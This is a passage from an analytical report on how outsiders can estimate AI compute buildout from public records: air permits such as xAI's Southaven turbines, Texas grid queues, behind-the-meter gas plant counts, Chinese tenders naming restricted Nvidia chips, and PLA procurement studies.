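xAI did apply for a permit in Southaven, but for 41 permanent turbines that would replace the temporary ones. The Southern Environmental Law Center dates the application to 14 January 2026. This was probably a revised version, because the NAACP notice cites an application from July 2025, and the state's order describes a process of about seven months. The state published the draft permit on 16 January and approved it in March, so the public learned of the plan about six months after the regulator did.

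The permit gave a reasonable forecast of the permanent plant, which xAI had told the regulator would have a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, but it was a poor guide to the power available in the meantime. By July the temporary turbines had almost 50% more capacity than the planned permanent plant, and the permit covered none of them. Supply problems had also delayed some of the permanent turbines.

The July order bars xAI from bringing in more temporary turbines and requires it to retire the existing ones in stages by July 2027. Eleven were due to be retired in August 2026, and *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* (Hardiman, 2026) reported on 31 August that the company had removed 11. The schedule allows 58 to remain in early December and 42 at the start of 2027. Although the turbines never had permits, MZX Tech must now report to the regulator every two weeks which ones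 it has shut down.

### Whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

The Clean Air Act's permit rules apply to stationary sources, and the dispute is mainly about whether the turbines count as stationary. The stricter review for major sources starts, in this case, at 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

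Mississippi's regulator decided that the turbines did not need permits. In a July 2025 letter, it called them "mobile sources" because each would stay on a trailer and leave within 12 months. The NAACP replies that Mississippi's federally approved rules contain no exemption for temporary equipment. It also argues that "mobile sources" means vehicles such as cars, trains and aircraft, which have their own emission rules, and not a power plant on trailers.

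Federal policy mostly supports the NAACP. On 15 January 2026 the EPA (2026) published new emission standards for stationary turbines, a category that includes turbines on trailers as long as they don't move while running. It also created a separate class, with its own emission limits, for temporary turbines, which can stay in one place for up to 24 months. The agency warned that exempting portable turbines could leave them with no emission standards.

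Clark Hill, a law firm, notes that the EPA thinks it could regulate such turbines as "nonroad engines", a type of mobile source, if it first changed its rules. The turbines would then no longer need the permits that stationary sources require. Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* explains that the new standards already contain an exemption for portable turbines, but that nobody can use it until the EPA adopts nonroad standards for them. Trinity corresponded with Mississippi's regulator on xAI's behalf, so it has no obvious reason to interpret the rule against xAI's interests.

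Mississippi's regulator told Floodlight that the EPA's rule changed nothing under state law. In the July order, it agreed with MZX Tech that the turbines had not violated the state's permit rules, and it let 13 of them stay beyond the original 12 months. The plaintiffs' lawyers complained to the Memphis Flyer that the regulator and MZX Tech had negotiated the order in secret.

The NAACP had sued in April, asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, arguing that a shutdown would threaten AI innovation and national security. Gaffney reports that a Pentagon official swore that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models capable of supporting national security work. Judge Debra Brown refused the department's request on 19 October. Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP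 to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit.

On 30 October Judge Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. She ruled that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan, that the NAACP has the right to sue, and that such suits are constitutional. The regulator's letter did not bind the court. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) notes that the ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law, and that the company has asked an appeals court to pause the case. But xAI has lost its main defence for now, and the state's order makes it hard to dispute that the turbines were there.

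The outcome will affect how much observers can learn from air permits. If other courts follow Judge Brown, a company that wants to start quickly with rented turbines will have to apply for a permit first, and the public will often get notice before the equipment arrives. If the EPA reclassifies the turbines, a data centre could run on more than a gigawatt of them without this kind of permit.

### What a missing permit tells an observer

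The health department's answer in August 2024 was accurate, but it did not show whether Colossus 1 had turbines. A search for permits finds none if a site has no turbines, if the regulator has exempted them, or if the owner never applied.

A missing permit is more informative when it conflicts with other evidence. According to the NAACP notice, the Memphis utility said in May 2025 that it had discussed supplying Colossus 2 with up to 1.1 gigawatts but had received no final request. If a large data centre has no firm grid supply and no permit for its own power plant, either it is far from opening or its owner plans to get electricity in a way that the public files don't show. The second explanation became much more likely two months later, when xAI's affiliate bought an old power plant.

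The other evidence in Southaven also had limits. The regulator's emails were the most detailed, giving the turbines' model and capacity and the company's plans, but only someone who already suspected something would have asked for them. Aerial photographs gave reliable counts and thermal images showed which turbines were running, but both required a known location and money for a flight. Neighbours could hear the turbines without equipment, but they raised the alarm three months after the first delivery and couldn't say how many there were.

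xAI also attracted far more attention than most developers do. Lawyers had already followed it for a year in Memphis when it moved into Southaven. At a site with fewer watchers, the same equipment might run unnoticed for longer.

DataOne, a data centre in Vineland, New Jersey, that is due to supply Microsoft with computing power, has 62 unpermitted gas generators. Floodlight's *One of East Coast’s largest data centers accused of ‘violating federal law'* reports that DataOne had applied for a permit for more than 30 large gas engines, but withdrew the application in May 2026 after the state found deficiencies. DataOne said it would use fuel cells instead. Someone who read only the permit file could have concluded that DataOne had given up on gas engines.

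Maintenance logs suggest that DataOne had switched on the first generators the previous October. A couple living nearby had been complaining about the noise since November, and thermal footage from late June appears to show 25 generators running. State inspectors noticed them on 29 July, about nine months after the first one started. Floodlight later filmed at least 45 running. New Jersey, unlike Mississippi, did not treat the equipment as exempt, but the public got no more warning from its permit files.

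## Planned power plants and grid requests that may never be built

xAI and DataOne ran gas generators that did not appear in their permits. Many other developers do the reverse and file plans for power they will never use. In August 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, had an estimated 474 gigawatts of requests from large power users, according to Walton (2026), in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*. The total had been 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and about 226 in November 2025.

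Texas's queue of large electricity users asking to connect to the grid reached 438 gigawatts in June 2026, and data centres made up almost 90% of it (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). If data centres still made up that share in August, their requests would be enough to power about 360 sites the size of OpenAI's in Abilene.

### Why one data centre can file several requests

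A utility studies an interconnection request by adding the proposed data centre to a computer model of its network and looking for lines and transformers that would overload. The developer usually makes its main financial commitment only after seeing the results.

Developers can't know beforehand which utility will offer power soonest. In *Bypassing the Grid*, a June 2026 Cleanview report, Thomas says a connection can take seven years in Virginia's main data-centre district. He estimates that an AI data centre earns $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. Opening a 300-megawatt site one year earlier would therefore bring in at least $3 billion, so it makes sense to apply in several places and build wherever the power arrives first. Cleanview calls this the "phantom project" phenomenon, according to the American Public Power Association.

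Suppose a developer needs 300 megawatts and requests that amount in four places. The requests total 1,200 megawatts, but 900 of those will never be built even if the developer's plans succeed. Competition can also inflate the total. If four developers each request power in the hope of attracting the same AI company, none has filed a duplicate, but at least three will have to find another tenant or give up. Shell companies make both kinds of double counting harder to spot.

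ERCOT's recent forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, but ERCOT itself says they are wrong because of the influx of data centres, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026). That is a good reason to reject the total, but it doesn't show what share of it to expect.

### Fees, contracts and an audit

In June 2025, Texas passed a law, Senate Bill 6, to discourage speculative requests. Anyone requesting 75 megawatts or more must pay at least $100,000 for the first study and tell the utility about similar requests elsewhere in the state. The fee is tiny compared with $3 billion, and developers don't have to disclose alternative sites in other states, such as Ohio.

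Ohio's largest data-centre cluster is in the region of PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, where developers apply to the local utility. One such utility, AEP Ohio, stopped signing new data-centre agreements in March 2023 while it studied an expected 30 gigawatts of extra demand. It started again in July 2025 under stricter terms. According to Thomas, a data centre must now pay, for 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity it requests. A developer that asks for 1,000 megawatts and uses 300 would pay for 850. A signed agreement under these terms is therefore much better evidence that a project will be built than a place in the Texas queue.

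Texas went further on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue. Projects that don't disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effect on the community could be refused a connection (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT delayed Batch Zero, the first group of requests under its new study process. A survey of more than 400 data centres followed (KWBU, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*), and ERCOT aims to complete the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

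The audit could help outsiders a great deal if Texas publishes the owners' names, which most requests and permits obscure. So far, it has made Texas records harder to interpret. Rains (2026) reports in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* that state environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data-centre permits by 18 November. A dip in Texas permits during the autumn may therefore reflect the governor's order rather than a fall in demand.

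### How much private gas power is real

Many developers plan to avoid the queue by building a behind-the-meter plant, which supplies a site directly rather than through the public grid. Cleanview has the most detailed public account of these plants. Its researchers went through hundreds of air permits, securities filings, utility filings and press releases to find what equipment each developer planned to install. They then checked high-resolution satellite images to see whether anyone was building the plants.

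The February 2026 edition of the report found 46 data centres planning 56 gigawatts of their own power. By June there were 59, with about 90 gigawatts:

| Stage in June 2026 | Data centres | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

xAI's turbines made up three quarters of the operating capacity. Ten turbines in Abilene and a plant in Virginia supplied the rest.

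In October, *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Applying those increases to the June table gives a little under 4 gigawatts operating and a little over 4 under construction. These figures are rough because Cleanview started recording the status of each generating unit separately between June and October.

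Thomas's report uses "under construction" in two ways. The 1.1 gigawatts in the June table covers plants where work on the power equipment had begun. Elsewhere, the report gives about 7.8 gigawatts for projects under construction that could start producing power in 2027, which includes any site where crews are working on the data centre itself. At OpenAI's Frontier site in Texas, for example, five buildings were going up but satellite images showed no generators. Someone who compared the two numbers without reading the definitions could wrongly conclude that construction had increased sevenfold.

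### Why other counts are higher

Three other organisations publish totals. In Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues' *The Power Behind AI*, the Environmental Integrity Project, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter pollution rules, counts 74 planned gas plants. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports the worldwide figures BloombergNEF gave in March. Day and Chediak's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026) and EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* report its later American figures. Global Energy Monitor, a non-profit that tracks power plants, has the highest total, reported in Martos's *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*.

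| Count | Date (2026) | Area | Planned capacity | Under construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview, in Thomas | October | US | Over 100 GW | About 4 GW (implied) |
| Environmental Integrity Project, in Bird and colleagues | Around mid-year | US | 143 GW | Not given |
| BloombergNEF, in Bloomberg | March | World | 114 GW | 7.5 GW |
| BloombergNEF, in Day and Chediak | August | US | 126 GW | Not given |
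| BloombergNEF, in EconoTimes | November | US | 165 GW | Not given |
| Global Energy Monitor, in Martos | August | US | 189 GW | 16.9 GW |

Some of the disagreement comes from the estimates' different dates, since BloombergNEF's American total grew by almost a third in three months. Whether an estimate includes later phases probably matters more. Cleanview lists only the first phase of the Monarch campus in West Virginia, at 2 gigawatts. Bird and colleagues estimate that Monarch could emit 46 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. The 74 plants they cover average about 4.6 million tons per gigawatt, so they seem to count roughly 10 gigawatts at Monarch. That campus alone could therefore account for about 8 gigawatts of the difference.

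Bird and colleagues also include plants whose developers have not yet applied for a permit, and seven plants with no known location. For seven of the ten plants with the highest potential emissions, they had to estimate the emissions instead of taking them from permit documents. Including these plants and estimates is reasonable in a study of how much pollution the industry might cause, but observers should not use 143 gigawatts as a forecast of how much computing power is coming. BloombergNEF doesn't treat its own total as a forecast either.

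### What to discount at each stage

Nobody has a reliable completion rate for these planned plants, because developers announced 92% of the capacity listed in Cleanview's June report after the start of 2025. The best substitute is Cleanview's forecast that 2.8 to 3.2 gigawatts would be operating by the end of 2026, which is about what was already operating or under construction in June. For the end of 2027, the forecast ranges from 5 to 13 gigawatts. The high figure assumes that every project with a signed tenant stays on schedule, and the low one assumes that many are late.

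Between 2 and 10 gigawatts would therefore have to come from the 86 gigawatts that were only permitted or announced in June, which is 2% to 12%. If it all came from permitted plants, 6% to 31% of permitted capacity would open by the end of 2027. For a forecast about 18 months ahead, an observer could reasonably treat the stages like this:

- Operating: count all of the capacity, but don't assume that it all runs, since only about half of xAI's turbines in Southaven did.
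- Under construction: count nearly all of it if the generators themselves are going in, and allow for delays of several months.
- Permitted: count between a twentieth and a third. The higher end is only sensible for plants with a signed tenant and visible work on the site.
- Announced: count nothing until there is a tenant, a permit or an equipment order.

These discounts depend heavily on the judgement of one company, Cleanview, which sells access to its data. Its forecast may also have been too low, since the October total of nearly 4 gigawatts already exceeds what Thomas had expected by December. Developers may have worked faster than he thought, or Cleanview may have found plants it had previously missed. One of the largest operating plants, Novva's in West Jordan, Utah, started up with almost no media attention. The discounts should be smaller for dates after 2027, because many delayed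 projects will still open.

Whether a project has a signed tenant is often more informative than its official stage. Fermi America's website describes its Project Matador in Texas, which could reach 17 gigawatts, as under construction. But Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that satellite images had shown no noticeable work for months. Fermi couldn't raise the money because it had no tenant. Cleanview found that some such developers promote gigawatt sites in the hope of attracting a customer, so their announcements are partly advertising. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers had signed leases for more than 10 gigawatts of behind-the-meter power by June, and by October Anthropic had become one of the largest buyers.

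Another useful check is whether a planned plant has an identified equipment manufacturer. The market shares in Thomas imply that Cleanview had identified the manufacturer for about 27 gigawatts, less than a third of the June total. Some of that equipment will be late too. Oracle and OpenAI's Project Jupiter in New Mexico is supposed to get 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which was making 1 gigawatt a year for all its customers and hoped to reach 2 gigawatts a year by the end of 2026.

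Permits can also go out of date quickly. Jupiter's developers first planned to use gas turbines and diesel generators, then switched their plans entirely to fuel cells in April 2026, partly because of local opposition. An analyst using the original plans would have known the site and approximate capacity but looked for the wrong equipment in satellite images.

### A hidden customer in Ohio and hidden equipment in West Virginia

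Real projects can be hard to recognise in the files. Meta is building an 800-acre data centre near Bowling Green, Ohio. Its details were obscure for nearly two years because Meta filed them as "Project Accordion" through a subsidiary, Liames LLC, according to Reuters' *Left in the Dark*. The site's gas plant, Apollo, belongs to Will Power LLC, a subsidiary of the pipeline company Williams. The plant's paperwork listed Liames as the customer.

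The Ohio Power Siting Board approved Apollo on 3 February 2026, less than three months after it received the plans. The draft air permit became public in March, after construction had started. Breanne Kidd, who runs a daycare across the street, told Reuters that nobody had informed her about the plant. Williams expects to finish the plant in summer 2027, so an observer who knew what Liames was could still have learned about it more than a year before completion.

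The Apollo gas plant's capacity of 350 megawatts is a poor measure of the data centre's size. The site is within a few hundred feet of a large substation, and Meta told local policymakers in January 2025 that it would pay for substations and transmission lines. Thomas infers that Meta will eventually connect the site to the grid. If so, the data centre could draw far more power than the plant can supply.

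Fundamental Data proposes to build the Ridgeline project, a 5-gigawatt complex of gas and solar power with a data centre, in Tucker County, West Virginia. The state granted the gas plant an air permit in 2025, but Reuters found key technical details blacked out in the public documents. Officials said this was necessary to protect confidential information. Because Fundamental Data is a developer and not an AI company, observers can't tell from its name who will use the computers.

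Ridgeline's redactions are harder to get around than Meta's use of a subsidiary. Researchers can often trace a hidden owner. Day and Chediak report, for example, that in August 2026 Cleanview identified Amazon as the developer of an 8,000-acre site in Pecos County, Texas. But if a regulator redacts the equipment details, outsiders may have to wait until the machines arrive and count them in overhead images. Until then, they can't properly check whether Ridgeline's 5-gigawatt plan is serious.

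Other records can at least show whether the project is still active. *Contested 5-GW Ridgeline Gas, Solar, and Data-Center Complex in West Virginia* (Patel, 2026) reports that state regulators rejected a challenge over whether Fundamental Data controls the site. This removes one obstacle, but the project would still need a tenant. Zoning files may not help much, since a 2025 state law exempts certain data centres with their own power supply from local zoning.

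### Nondisclosure agreements and Ohio's records law

Some developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements before discussing a project with them. Meta told Reuters that such agreements are standard when companies choose a site and don't stop its partners from talking to the public. Supporters of confidentiality say it protects sensitive business information. This makes some sense early on, because landowners could raise their prices if they knew Meta was the buyer, and a competitor could try to get the same land or power first.

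The argument is much weaker once the company has bought the land and construction has begun, yet Apollo's paperwork named only Liames when the plant came up for approval. After criticism of its projects in Wisconsin, Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using these agreements anywhere in the country, which also suggests that developers can manage without them.

Ohio, by contrast, passed a law in 2025 that lets certain behind-the-meter plants win approval in as little as 45 days. Thomas notes that this process requires no public notice, hearing or consultation with local officials. Apollo had a public hearing in April, but it was for the air permit and came two months after the siting board had approved the plant.

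Ohio lawmakers recently shielded large projects such as data centres from public records laws, and officials who release protected information could face criminal charges. State senator Brian Chavez, who added the provision, did not respond to Reuters. His two largest donors in 2025, a construction union that supports data centres and the utility NiSource, each gave $10,000, but the donations don't show why he added the provision.

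The threat of prosecution could discourage officials from releasing even information that the law doesn't protect. In Perrysburg Township, near Bowling Green, Christine Coultrip told Reuters that her neighbours had received offers to buy their land for a possible data centre, but that local officials wouldn't give her any details. If Ohio officials stop discussing projects at county meetings, researchers will learn less from local news and have to rely more on state air permits, which for Apollo came after construction had started.

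## Chinese tenders and project approvals that mention restricted chips

American permits rarely name the chips a data centre will use, but some Chinese documents do. In July 2025, Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centres in the country's western deserts. The United States had restricted sales of such chips to China since 2022 and had not granted the licences these purchases would need.

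Reuters' *China's military and government buy Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024) reports that Chinese buyers can name the chips openly because buying and selling them is legal in China. But the companies in the desert had only described what they wanted to buy, much like the developers in the Texas queue.

### Plans for the western deserts

Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* gives more of Bloomberg's figures. The 39 data centres were mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai. One state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, would get about 70% of the capacity, or roughly 80,500 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The two chips have the same peak speed, so the 39 sites together would have about 115,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than a single building at OpenAI's Abilene site. This would still be a big increase for China, since two senior Biden administration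 officials estimated that the whole country had about 25,000 banned chips.

Bloomberg used three kinds of document:

- An investment approval is a local government's permission for a construction project. The company describes what it intends to build, and in these cases it named the chips. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* dates the approvals to the last quarter of 2024, at least six months before Bloomberg's report.
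- A tender shows that the buyer wants offers, but not that anyone can supply the chips.
- A company filing describes a project to a regulator or to investors, and may name the customer. In a later example from Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips*, a company in Hubei province filed plans to install 128 H200 servers for China Unicom, a telephone company.

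None of Bloomberg's documents explained how the companies would get the chips. Bloomberg confirmed that a data centre was under construction on the outskirts of Yiwu County. Eight data-centre operators there ignored or refused its interview requests, or agreed and then cancelled.

People familiar with the US government's smuggling investigations told Bloomberg that they knew of no network able to deliver more than 100,000 banned chips to one place. This is slightly weaker evidence because they hadn't known about the Xinjiang projects. But Bloomberg also found no evidence that China had 115,000 of the chips or could get them.

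Satellite images could test the size of the Yiwu project better than its choice of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 80,500 of them would need about 98 megawatts of IT power, with the usual allowance for other equipment. A finished site with cooling for only 20 megawatts could not run them all, but sufficient cooling would not show that the chips were H100s, because they could still be Huawei's.

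Several Chinese projects plan to use both restricted Nvidia chips and Chinese chips. A June 2025 tender for a site in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, lists more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 Nvidia gaming cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei chips. Another project in northern Xinjiang would have 1,000 servers with Chinese chips and only 100 with H100s or H200s. Either data centre could open on time without any H200s, so its opening wouldn't prove that the company got the chips it had planned to buy.

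The companies may also have had reasons to exaggerate. Local officials in Xinjiang offered investors a 20% discount on electricity and other incentives. A company that wants cheap power and land could propose a more impressive data centre than it can equip, and an approval would not reveal this.

Some Chinese announcements give only a total speed, which is harder to interpret than a number of chips because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Xinjiang's government says an existing data centre provides 24,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). Tom's Hardware equates this to about 12,000 H100s, which is right if the government measured speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so if the government used that measure, the site would have the equivalent of about 24,000.

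### Universities that bought a few chips at a time

Records of completed purchases are better evidence than plans. In its January 2024 review, Reuters found more than 100 tenders in which Chinese state bodies had bought Nvidia's A100 chip, and dozens of purchases of the slower A800 after the United States banned its export in October 2023. According to Reuters, the documents showed that dozens of organisations had received restricted chips.

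The quantities were small. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought six A100s to train a model, and Tsinghua University bought two H100s. The sellers were largely unknown companies, and neither Nvidia nor its approved retailers were among them. Reuters contacted ten of the suppliers, but none answered.

Searching tenders for chip names will miss some purchases because a buyer may name only the server. C4ADS, a non-profit research group in Washington, therefore searched for both restricted chips and servers that would contain them. It reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for a New York Times investigation published in August 2024 and identified 12 state-affiliated buyers. *Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte suspected of illegally exporting advanced Nvidia chips* (TechNode, 2024) summarises a Reuters review that found restricted chips in those three manufacturers' servers, whose buyers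 included Hubei's earthquake agency and a space science centre.

The most recent review, *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), covers 26 procurement and corporate records from 2026. It reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan. The university, which researches military aircraft and missiles, has been on the US Entity List since 2001, so exporters need a licence to supply it with controlled technology, and the US government normally refuses to grant one.

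The university had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing power. If each covered different hardware, the university rented at least 56 restricted chips and bought only two. A search for purchases alone would have missed nearly all the computing power it was using.

The university paid about 437,000 yuan for each H200 it bought, and 441,700 yuan to rent eight of them for seven months. The rent works out to about 11 yuan per chip per hour if the university could use the chips around the clock. A separate contract for another university lists a price of 10 yuan an hour for the H800, an older restricted chip. The similar prices suggest that these were ordinary commercial deals, but the records contain little information about where the rented servers were or how the chips got there.

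Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes a CNN investigation that found at least six blacklisted universities had reported buying restricted chips. Two of them, both known for military ties, had done so within the previous few months.

None of these purchases would matter much to a frontier AI company. The outright purchases that Baptista describes add up to 20 chips, while one Abilene building has about 50,000 newer ones. The purchases matter more for judging whether export controls work and for learning which military researchers have access to good hardware. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Reuters that the controls were mainly meant to make large clusters hard to build, and that it was unrealistic to expect them to stop every chip. Twenty chips spread over several institutions are consistent with that aim, though a finished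 cluster of 80,500 chips in Yiwu would not be.

### What a notice proves under changing export rules

An award notice is stronger evidence than a tender because Chinese law requires a public body to check that the supplier can deliver before it announces the winner. Evidence that the chips were used is stronger still, because it implies that they arrived. In late 2025, researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities published a paper stating that they had trained a model on four H200s.

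Even a proven purchase doesn't show that anyone broke American law. Nvidia replied to the April 2024 review that the tenders were for products widely available before the latest restrictions, and that sellers might have had old stock. How plausible this is depends on the chip:

| Chip | US rules on exports to China | Likely source of a chip bought later |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Banned since September 2022 | Old stock, or an export without a licence |
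| A800, H800 | Banned since October 2023 | Old stock, or an export without a licence |
| H200 | Banned until January 2026, then allowed case by case | Before 2026, an export without a licence; since then, possibly a licensed import |

The H200 went on sale in 2024, when exporting it to China was already banned. Stock imported before the ban therefore can't explain the tenders from 2025, such as one from an air force medical university for eight H200s. For purchases since January 2026, the question is more often who the buyer is, because an ordinary Chinese company may now own H200s that Nvidia exported legally. The new policy did not lift the restrictions on Entity List organisations, and it requires safeguards to stop them from using the exported chips remotely. The two H200s in Xi'an could have entered China legally and still reached a buyer that American rules were supposed to exclude.

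Vague product names can make it hard to tell whether a buyer got a restricted chip. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) examines a June 2026 award notice for a blacklisted computing centre's purchase of Nvidia equipment for 148,500 yuan. The notice lists a graphics card, "RTX5090", and a small desktop AI computer. Nvidia makes a standard RTX 5090, which needs a licence for export to China, and special versions for the Chinese market with slightly different names. The notice doesn't make clear which version the centre bought. It gives the quantity as "one batch" and the brand as "Yixin", which belongs to the supplier, so anyone searching the brand column for Nvidia would have missed the purchase.

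### What China's military buys

*Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used procurement records to examine China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). It found that the PLA was getting commercial technology from private Chinese companies and from abroad, and was focusing on autonomous underwater vehicles and ways to jam American sensors and networks.

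A larger study followed in September 2025. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, analysed 2,857 award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They picked these out of a much larger collection in four steps:

1. They searched the notices for Chinese terms related to AI.
2. They sorted the results with longer lists of terms that pointed towards or away from AI in the project's title.
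3. They asked one of OpenAI's language models whether each notice fitted their definition.
4. They accepted the answer if the two methods agreed. If not, a person read the notice and decided.

The broad definition includes data collection and any hardware that may use or support AI. Terms that counted in favour of AI when they appeared in a title include "data", "server" and "drone". An ordinary server could pass both tests without anyone reading the notice, though the researchers checked some results by hand. The total of 2,857 is therefore better understood as a count of purchases that could involve AI than of AI systems.

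The notices name 1,560 winners. McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 that had won at least two contracts, counting subsidiaries with their parent organisations. Nearly three quarters were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned, and two thirds of these were founded after 2010. State-owned companies and research institutes with defence ties still made up 11 of the top 15 suppliers. Few of the newer companies were under US sanctions, so a US exporter that checked only the sanctions lists would not recognise most of them as military suppliers.

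Military purchasing of this kind also seems to be growing. The researchers found 1,039 notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, though they report it as 16%. They left out the first four months of each year because some early 2023 notices were missing.

The study does not cover classified purchases, and the purchases it does cover are tiny by military standards. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. Private companies' share of these public contracts is probably higher than their share of all military AI work, because the PLA has good reason to advertise openly when it wants bids from companies it doesn't know, and it can invite established suppliers privately.

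Award notices name the winner but usually include little about what the military wanted. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) therefore examines more than 9,000 requests for proposals, which are issued before contracts are awarded, from the same two years. Some are very specific. One is for a system that can control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and others are for tools to create and detect deepfakes. Many of the budgets were small and the deadlines were often three to six months away, which suggests experiments rather than finished weapons. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

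Military tenders also mention chips. *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that the data company WireScreen found the PLA had sought Nvidia hardware through commercial firms and other institutions between 2019 and 2025. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, analysed several hundred PLA tenders from 2025 and found that more contractors claimed to use only Chinese hardware, such as Huawei's chips. Reuters (2025) could not independently confirm this.

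A contractor's claim to use only Chinese chips is weak evidence because the Chinese government has been pressing companies to buy them. It has banned some American chips and offered energy subsidies of up to 50% to buyers of domestic ones, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. A contractor that still used Nvidia chips would have a commercial reason not to mention them.

Tenders can also show which models an organisation uses. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* used procurement records to trace models from the Chinese company DeepSeek into military and police projects, and found that private companies led the military sales. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a contractor can build a military product on one without buying anything from DeepSeek. DeepSeek's own contracts would therefore show only part of the military's use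 of its models.

### American contracts with AI companies

American contract records show more clearly which frontier AI companies work for the government. In mid-2025 the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These maximums don't show how much the Pentagon will spend, how much compute it will use or what its staff will do with the models.

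US federal agencies must publish lists of how they use AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (Atkinson and O'Bryan, 2026) notes that auditors have found these lists incomplete or inaccurate. Procurement disclosures can be late and selective, and they reveal formal purchases more readily than everyday use.

The two researchers also looked for AI-written text in government publications by running 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese sources through a commercial AI detector. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021. In 2026 it flagged an average of 7% of the text in the Chinese documents and 5% in the American ones, but the margins of error overlap too much to show which government uses AI more. The highest Chinese figure, 13%, was for the internet regulator, which keeps the country's public register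 of AI services.

This method requires no cooperation from the government, but it can't yet identify which company's model wrote a text. It is also least useful for the work that interests outsiders most, such as military planning, because a planner's notes are unlikely to be published. A contract with OpenAI or a tender that names DeepSeek is much better evidence of who supplies whom.

### When the documents disappear

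Outsiders have already lost access to some Chinese sources. In April 2023 CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, suspended foreign access to part of its collection. In February 2026 Probasco and colleagues reported that the 9,000 military requests in their study were no longer accessible online. They left out citations to individual documents for this reason and because the material was sensitive. They invited readers with questions to contact them.

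This makes the study hard to check. A reader can't look up the request for a system to control 80 aircraft, see whether the translation is fair, or judge how many of the 9,000 documents concern AI. Radio Free Asia avoided this problem by linking to a web archive copy of the Jinan notice. Researchers can protect their evidence by saving a public copy of each document as soon as they find it, before they contact the buyer or publish anything.

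It isn't clear that publicity caused the military requests to disappear, but it could easily have that effect. Studies like CSET's help American officials decide whom to sanction, which gives Chinese buyers and suppliers a reason to publish less. A researcher who names a small supplier may help stop its next shipment, but may also lead other suppliers to avoid appearing in the records.

So far, press coverage has not ended public access to the civilian records. Reuters reported on restricted chips in Chinese tenders in January 2024, April 2024 and December 2025, yet Northwestern Polytechnical University still posted its H200 purchase on its own website in October 2026. Public bodies may be more likely to make their notices vaguer than to stop publishing them, because they still need to attract bids. If more of them start to write "one batch" and list the supplier's brand instead of Nvidia's,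 fewer notices will mention Nvidia even if purchases don't fall. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the export ban was working or that buyers had switched to Huawei.

CSET can still study its own copies of the military documents, but they end in December 2024. Its 2026 study therefore describes what the PLA wanted before January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the model that made the company famous.

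## Securities filings by AI companies and their suppliers

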